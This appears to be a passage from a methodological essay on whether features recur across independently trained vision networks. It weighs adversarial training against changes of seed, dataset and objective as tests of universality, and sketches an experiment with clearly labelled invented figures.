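No published study appears to have matched individual features between independently trained standard and robust vision networks, either with a shared dictionary or by comparing curve detectors. The closest is Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, who followed single neurons through standard training and then adversarial training. They measured the similarity between a neuron's weights *w* at the end of standard training and its weights *w*′ after adversarial training:

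$$\theta(w,w')=\frac{|\langle w,w'\rangle|}{\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert w'\rVert_2}$$

A score of 1 means the weights have the same pattern, apart from scale and sign, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. Most neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored around 0.8 or more. Scores between a neuron's random starting weights and its trained weights were around 0.2 or less, as were scores between different neurons.

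Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training keeps the old features and "purifies" each one by removing a small, fragile part, without adding new features. They prove this for a two-layer network trained on simplified data, in which each input combines a few features from a long list. Under standard training, a neuron learns mainly one feature but also picks up traces of nearly all the others.

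Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.005 on each of 9,999 others. An ordinary input with 20 of those other features, each of strength 1, changes the neuron's activation by 0.1. But an attacker who can shift each of the 9,999 features by 0.02 can change the activation by about 1, as much as if the neuron's own feature had appeared. Setting the small weights to zero protects the neuron from this attack, yet the new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the old ones.

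In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, most features survive robust training in a cleaner form, so sorting them into "kept" and "dropped" is too crude. In Elimadi's account, by contrast, whole features disappear. Both could be right about different cases, since Elimadi made the fragile features separate from the start, while Allen-Zhu and Li studied fragility within each feature.

However, the experimental setup made features more likely to survive adversarial training. Training began from the standard network's weights, so each neuron started with its old feature. For ResNet-34, Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped as soon as the network reached a target level of robustness, because neurons can change a lot, and even swap places, if training continues. Adversarial training from random weights gave almost the same accuracy under attack (42.3% versus 42.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 1), but that doesn't show whether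 it produced the same features.

Their ResNet-34 experiments also complicate the stitching results. They fixed the early layers of a robust network and trained the later layers from scratch with standard training. The resulting network had 0% accuracy under attack, whereas Balogh and Jelasity attached a standard network's last blocks to a robust front and kept its robustness. The new layers may have learned to use fragile signals that remained in the robust layers' output. By contrast, the stitched blocks had been trained as part of a different network, and the small layer inserted to connect them had less freedom to find such signals.

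A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two networks, could provide a more direct test. Each feature has a vector in both networks, and if that vector's length is close to zero in one network, the feature belongs only to the other. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one on standard and robust networks to find out whether adversarial training adds defensive variants of existing features or replaces fragile ones.

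Researchers have used crosscoders to compare language models, but the method tends to class too many features as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports this problem in two models trained separately from scratch, where many of the features classed as shared had almost unrelated directions in the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one remedy, which reserves a tenth of the dictionary for shared features so that the rest can specialise.

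Separately trained networks can store the same feature in different directions, so two networks may share a feature even if the directions are unrelated. But false matches are a serious risk when comparing standard and robust networks, because their activations differ so much. Researchers would need to check that the same images activate each supposedly shared feature in both networks, including images altered to separate properties that usually occur together.

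Curve detectors would be a good place to start, because Cammarata and colleagues' drawn curves already provide such images. They also asked whether "combing", the response to short lines perpendicular to a curve, persists in robust networks, and that question seems to be unanswered.

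## Whether changing the objective tests more than changing seeds or datasets

Adversarial training looks like a more demanding test of universality than another random seed or another dataset. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A test of universality is more severe the likelier it is to expose a feature that isn't universal.
2. A new seed leaves the data, the architecture and the objective as they were.
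3. Adversarial training alters a network's representations far more than a new seed does.
4. The datasets that researchers usually compare have similar sources and similar labels.
5. Replacing the standard objective with an adversarial one is therefore a more severe test than changing the seed or the dataset.

As it stands, the first premise favours tests that eliminate every feature, so it needs the added condition that the test leaves most universal features in place. Even then, how severe a test is depends on the rival explanation. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, changing the objective gave strong evidence against one rival and none against another. The conclusion can therefore hold only for a named rival, and the obvious candidate is that a feature recurs because standard training rewards it.

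### What new seeds already expose

One could argue that changing seeds reveals a great deal. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) split each network's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much of the variation they carry. They then tested how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict each component on new photographs. A component's universality score is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across all the other networks.

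One of their comparisons used 20 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seed. Most of the 36,596 components in these networks scored close to zero. Changing the seed is therefore already a demanding test, judged by the number of components it eliminates.

But this count weights every component equally, including those that carry hardly any variation. The components that carried the most variation typically scored high, although there were exceptions even among the top ten. Chen and Bonner suggest that some components that didn't recur may be remnants of the random starting weights.

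Seeds are good at exposing accidents of this kind, but they can't show why the remaining features recur.

### How much adversarial training changes

The main evidence for the third premise is that CKA on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.97 for two standard networks to 0.54 for a standard and a robust one. The difference is smaller on STIR, which measures shared invariances. There the mixed pair scores between 0.05 and 0.20 below the standard pair, depending on which networks supply the images. "Far more" therefore fairly describes the CKA results but is too strong for the STIR results.

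Something other than the lower accuracy of robust networks must account for much of the fall in CKA. Nanda and colleagues used a one-step attack to train a partly robust network. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.2%, about halfway between the standard network's 95.0% and the fully robust network's 80.4%. If accuracy determined similarity, the partly robust network should resemble both about equally, but its CKA was 0.89 with the fully robust network and only 0.64 with the standard one.

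A harder objection to answer is that a large change isn't necessarily a good test. Randomizing all of a network's weights would change its representations drastically, but it wouldn't reveal which of the lost features were universal. The third premise supports the conclusion only if adversarial training mostly removes features that aren't universal.

### How different the usual datasets are

Researchers often compare closely related datasets. Mahner and colleagues compared six networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, with six trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000. Both datasets take their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of meanings. The two groups of networks had equally universal features on average.

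Mahner and colleagues also compared seven image–text models trained on different collections of web images. The models' universality scores varied less than those of seven networks picked at random from the full set of 162 (p = 0.009). But two of the collections came from the LAION project and two from MetaCLIP, so the similar scores don't show that training data generally has little effect.

The best objection to the fourth premise is that researchers can also choose datasets that differ much more. Mahner and colleagues examined four networks that differed only in their training images. The one trained only on faces had an average universality score of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects.

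The fourth premise therefore describes a habit rather than a limit on what datasets can test. Training on faces instead of objects might well change the features more than adversarial training does. But whatever the dataset, the standard objective still rewards fragile patterns that predict the labels. A new dataset exposes those patterns only if they stop predicting the labels there, and Ilyas and colleagues found that they still predicted the labels on newly collected photographs.

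### A filter, not an independent draw

Adversarial training trains a network to ignore small perturbations, so researchers know in advance that it will tend to discard features that such perturbations can disrupt. It therefore filters features for one known property, unlike an objective drawn at random from all those a network could have. A feature's survival under adversarial training is evidence that it is universal only if robust features are more likely to be universal than fragile ones.

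Suppose 100 features recur across seeds, and 60 of them would also recur under most other objectives. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 are robust, and that adversarial training keeps exactly those 50. The table shows two invented cases.

| Relation between robustness and universality | Universal among the 50 robust | Universal among the 50 fragile | Universal share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
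| Robust features are more often universal | 45 | 15 | 90% |
| No relation | 30 | 30 | 60% |

If adversarial training eliminates half of a network's 100 features, it is a useful test of universality only if the surviving features are more likely to be universal than the original 100 were. The representations may change just as much whether or not this is true.

The best evidence for the first case comes from Li and colleagues, who found that robust features stayed useful under every objective they tried, while non-robust features did not. That is encouraging, but much depends on this one study, which measured whole datasets instead of individual features.

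If adversarial training only filtered the features that standard training learns, a researcher could predict which features would survive with less computation, by perturbing some photographs slightly and measuring how much each feature of a standard network changes. Training a robust network would then add information only where the prediction failed.

Adversarial training evidently does more than remove fragile features, but nobody has measured how much more. Wei and colleagues found that networks can lose wheel detectors even when wheels are a robust cue. Allen-Zhu and Li found that fragile features can survive in a cleaner form. Gavrikov and Keuper found thresholding filters that are much more common in robust networks than in standard ones, and removing features can't add new ones.

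### What a missing feature means

A feature that disappears under adversarial training may still appear under every other objective, and so be universal across almost all the objectives that engineers use. Fine fur texture, for example, could help a network name animals, fill in hidden patches and match photographs to captions, even if a small perturbation can disrupt it. In the table above, 15 of the 50 features that disappear are universal, even in the favourable case.

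A robust network may also lack a feature because the network is less accurate or because, as Bereska and colleagues propose, adversarial training removes features when a network has little spare capacity. A researcher who fails to find a feature in one robust network should therefore look for it in a wider one, at a smaller perturbation radius, and under a third objective.

If a feature is claimed to appear in robust networks too, its reliable absence from them still refutes the claim. But that absence doesn't show that only standard training produces the feature.

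### Larger changes of objective

Adversarial training keeps the labels and usually the architecture, so a detector that exists only because of the labels can pass the test. Self-supervised learning removes the labels, so it may be the larger change.

Some evidence suggests that the task matters a lot. Mahner and colleagues examined the Taskonomy ResNet-50 networks, which were each trained on a different visual task using the same photographs. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation in the networks' universality scores. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal features, and networks trained on tasks involving two-dimensional image properties had the least.

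Chen and Bonner's results suggest that changing the objective tests little more than changing seeds. They compared 20 networks with different seeds, 19 with different architectures, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. The tasks included object classification, solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, and recognising how far an image had been rotated. In all three groups, most components were specific to one network, and a few appeared in almost all of them. Chen and Bonner concluded that architecture and task have only a weak influence on what networks share.

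If so, changing the objective might reveal little more than changing the seed does. But their groups aren't matched closely enough to establish this. The networks with different seeds were smaller and were trained on Tiny ImageNet, while those with different tasks were trained on the full ImageNet. A fair comparison would also need several seeds for each task. Their scoring is also lenient, because it counts a component as shared if any weighted sum of the other network's activations can reproduce it.

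A larger change also makes it harder to explain why a feature is missing. A self-supervised network trains without labels, minimises a different loss and often sees heavily cropped or recoloured photographs. If it lacks a feature, any of these differences could be the reason. Adversarial training changes less, so the cause is easier to identify. Schupbach values experiments that eliminate one rival explanation at a time for the same reason. Self-supervised learning is the better test of whether a feature depends on the labels, while adversarial training is the better test of whether it depends on a reward for fragile cues.

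The original argument's conclusion holds in a narrower form. Adversarial training is a more severe test than new seeds or the usual changes of dataset when the rival explanation for shared features is that standard training rewards fragile cues, but not when the rival explanation is a quirk of the photographs or labels.

### Similarity across different test images

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision networks on 23 datasets, and seems at first to support a stronger conclusion. But these were probe datasets, meaning images shown to the networks after training, not the data they were trained on.

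Their method works as follows:

1. Show one probe dataset to all 64 networks and calculate CKA for each of the 2,016 pairs.
2. Do the same with a second probe dataset.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of scores.
4. Repeat this for every pair of probe datasets, and for subsets of networks with the same objective, architecture, size or training data.

A high correlation means that the pairs of networks that are most similar on photographs of flowers, for example, are also most similar on satellite images. The average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised networks and lowest when image–text models were paired with supervised ones. Architecture and size mattered less than the objective.

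This result concerns how stable the similarity scores are, not how similar the networks are. Image–text models were the most similar to one another, but self-supervised models had the most stable similarities. The result also does not show that a new objective changes a network more than a new training set does. Objective and training data were heavily confounded in the survey. For instance, none of the image–text models had trained on ImageNet, and every network trained on ImageNet-21K was supervised.

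In a smaller test, Ciernik and colleagues separated the two factors by comparing four architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365 with the same supervised objective. Similarities among the Places365 networks were more stable across probe datasets than those among the ImageNet networks. Training data clearly matters when its content differs enough, which again suggests the fourth premise depends on which datasets researchers choose.

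In the survey, very high and very low CKA scores were also stable across probe datasets, while scores in the middle varied most. The score of 0.54 between a standard and a robust network is in the middle, and Nanda and colleagues measured it only on CIFAR-10 images. The gap between the effects of changing the seed and changing the objective could be quite different on other images.

### Does any single factor explain universality?

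Mahner and colleagues tested several possible explanations for why some networks have more universal features than others. In each comparison, they varied one factor and kept the others roughly constant.

| What varied | Networks | Difference in average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | Not significant, about 7% of variation |
| Type of task | 23 Taskonomy networks | Significant, about 60% of variation |
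| Self-supervised method | 10 ResNet-50s | Not significant after correction (p = 0.065) |
| Use of captions | 9 vision transformers | Not significant (p = 0.43), about 38% of variation |
| ImageNet or ImageNet-21K | 12 networks | None detected (p > 0.99) |

The conclusion that no single factor accounts for universality is a reasonable summary, but it isn't evidence that the objective hardly matters. The type of task is the only statistically significant factor in the table, and with nine or ten networks, even a large effect can fail to reach significance.

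A more basic problem with using these results to rank tests is that a network's score is its average match with all 161 others. Two networks can get the same score with no features in common, if each shares its features with a different half of the collection. Equal averages therefore don't show that changing a factor leaves the features unchanged. To find that out, researchers have to compare the networks directly with each other.

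Neither survey lists an adversarially trained network, and Chen and Bonner don't describe adversarial training among their tasks. So none of the three studies can show whether adversarial training changes features more or less than other objectives do.

### Chance and the highest attainable score

A recurrence score means little without knowing what unrelated features would score. Mahner and colleagues calculated a chance level for each component as follows:

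1. Match each of the 50 components in one network with a different component in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall fit.
2. Shuffle the order of the images in one network, so that any real correspondence disappears.
3. Match the components again and record the scores.
4. Repeat the shuffling 1,000 times and take the level that 95% of the shuffled scores fall below.

If *s* is the original score and *a* is this chance level, the adjusted score is

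$$s_{\text{adj}}=\frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

with negative values set to zero. A raw score of 0.40 with a chance level of 0.10 becomes 0.33, for example.

They also estimated the highest score a component could reach. The extraction method starts from random values, so its results differ slightly each time. They ran it five times on each network and found a median agreement of 0.84 between runs. The most universal component in the survey scored 0.54, which is 64% of that.

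This ceiling doesn't account for variation from the random seed used in training, because all five runs examined the same finished network. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that retraining each network would probably lower the ceiling. The most important missing number for judging severity is the score between two networks that differ only in their seed. If that score were 0.60, a score of 0.54 across the whole collection would mean that changes of architecture, data and objective had lowered the score very little, whereas if it were 0.80, those changes would have lowered it much more.

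Shuffling the images also doesn't rule out one uninteresting kind of agreement. Chen and Bonner tested 20 untrained networks with random weights and found that some components recurred in all of them. These seemed to reflect simple properties of the images, such as a gradual change from light to dark. A feature found in both a standard and a robust network might recur just because both apply convolutional filters to the same photographs.

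The content of the components can help separate the two cases. In the 100 most universal components from the last hidden layers of Chen and Bonner's networks with different tasks, images with similar captions tended to lie close together (a correlation of 0.35). For the most universal components of untrained networks, the correlation was only 0.03. Mahner and colleagues used a stricter measure, which requires single components to match, and untrained networks scored close to zero on it. Whichever measure it uses, a study of adversarial training should report how often the features it finds also appear in untrained networks.

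### A design that would decide the matter

The most direct way to compare the tests is to vary the seed, the dataset and the objective in one experiment. Researchers could use one architecture, two datasets with the same classes but unrelated sources, and two objectives, standard and adversarial. With three seeds for each combination, they would train 12 networks, each with a different seed so that no two start from the same weights.

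The 12 networks form 66 pairs. The last column gives invented results for the share of one network's features that the other also has.

| How the two networks differ | Pairs | Features that recur (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 12 | 90% |
| Seed and dataset | 18 | 75% |
| Seed and objective | 18 | 55% |
| Seed, dataset and objective | 18 | 46% |

Pairs of networks that differ only in their seed provide the missing ceiling, which is 90% of features shared. Relative to that ceiling, changing the dataset keeps 83% of the shared features (75/90), and changing the objective keeps 61% (55/90). If the two changes remove features independently, networks that differ in both should share 90% × 0.83 × 0.61, or 46%. A figure closer to 55% would mean that the new objective had already removed most of what the new dataset would have removed. The 66 pairs aren't independent, because each network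 appears in 11 of them, so researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole networks. Ideally, they would also train more than three networks per combination of dataset and objective.

These figures would show which change removes the most features, but not which test is the most severe. For that, researchers need some features whose status they already know. They could plant them by adding marks to the training images:

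| Planted mark that predicts the class | New seed | New dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large symbol in one dataset only | Recurs | Disappears | Recurs |
| Faint pattern in both datasets | Recurs | Recurs | Disappears |
| Large symbol in both datasets | Recurs | Recurs | Recurs |

The entries are predictions. The first mark imitates a quirk of a dataset, and the second imitates a fragile cue that standard training rewards. The third shows whether a test wrongly eliminates features that recur. Researchers should report the results for each mark separately, because which test did best overall would depend on how many marks of each kind they had planted.

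The experiment would need several controls, including one for accuracy, since a robust network may lack a feature only because it learned the task less well. Researchers could stop standard training early, when the network's accuracy on clean images matches that of the robust network. But a network stopped early may also lack features that develop late, so they should compare fully trained networks too, using only images that both classify correctly. Among the 101 networks for which Mahner and colleagues had ImageNet accuracies, accuracy was almost unrelated to universality (a rank correlation of −0.04). Accuracy may therefore matter less than expected, although none of those networks was robust.

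Another control is to use several perturbation radii and several robust training methods. If a feature disappears only at large radii, researchers can report the radius where it disappears. If it survives ordinary adversarial training but not TRADES or MART, its survival depends on the details of the method. This could happen, because Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained by these methods shared only some of their invariances.

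The most informative addition would be an objective unrelated to attacks, such as contrastive learning, that changes the representation about as much as adversarial training does. Researchers could adjust the contrastive training until the resulting network's CKA with the standard network was about as low as the robust network's. If both objectives eliminated largely the same features, adversarial training would fairly represent changes of objective in general. If they eliminated different features, the filter objection would be correct.

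Standard training, adversarial training at three radii, TRADES, MART and contrastive learning would make seven objectives. Using each objective on two datasets, with three seeds per dataset, would produce 42 networks. Training them would take a lot of compute on ImageNet but a manageable amount on images the size of CIFAR-10's.

### Shared networks

Training new networks would also avoid a problem in the existing evidence, where different studies may have measured the same training run. Robust networks take a lot of compute to train, so many researchers download them. Gavrikov and Keuper, Balogh and Jelasity, and Gorton and Lewis all studied robust networks that other people had trained. Chen and colleagues, Klabunde and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Tausani and colleagues all used a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 radius of 3. Some of these studies may have used the same downloaded file.

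The surveys by Mahner and colleagues and by Chen and Bonner also overlap, because both used the same four networks from Konkle and Alvarez (2022) to test the effect of different training images. Their agreement that some features recur across very different training images is therefore less independent than it looks.

Reusing networks makes results easier to compare and is a good way to check whether two measurement methods agree. But it can't show whether a finding depends on an accident of training, such as an unusual learning rate or a seed that happened to work well. Stegenga and Menon's inferential bottleneck applies here, because every result relies on the same few training runs. A new seed is generally a weak test of universality, but it is the first test to try when a finding rests on a single published network.
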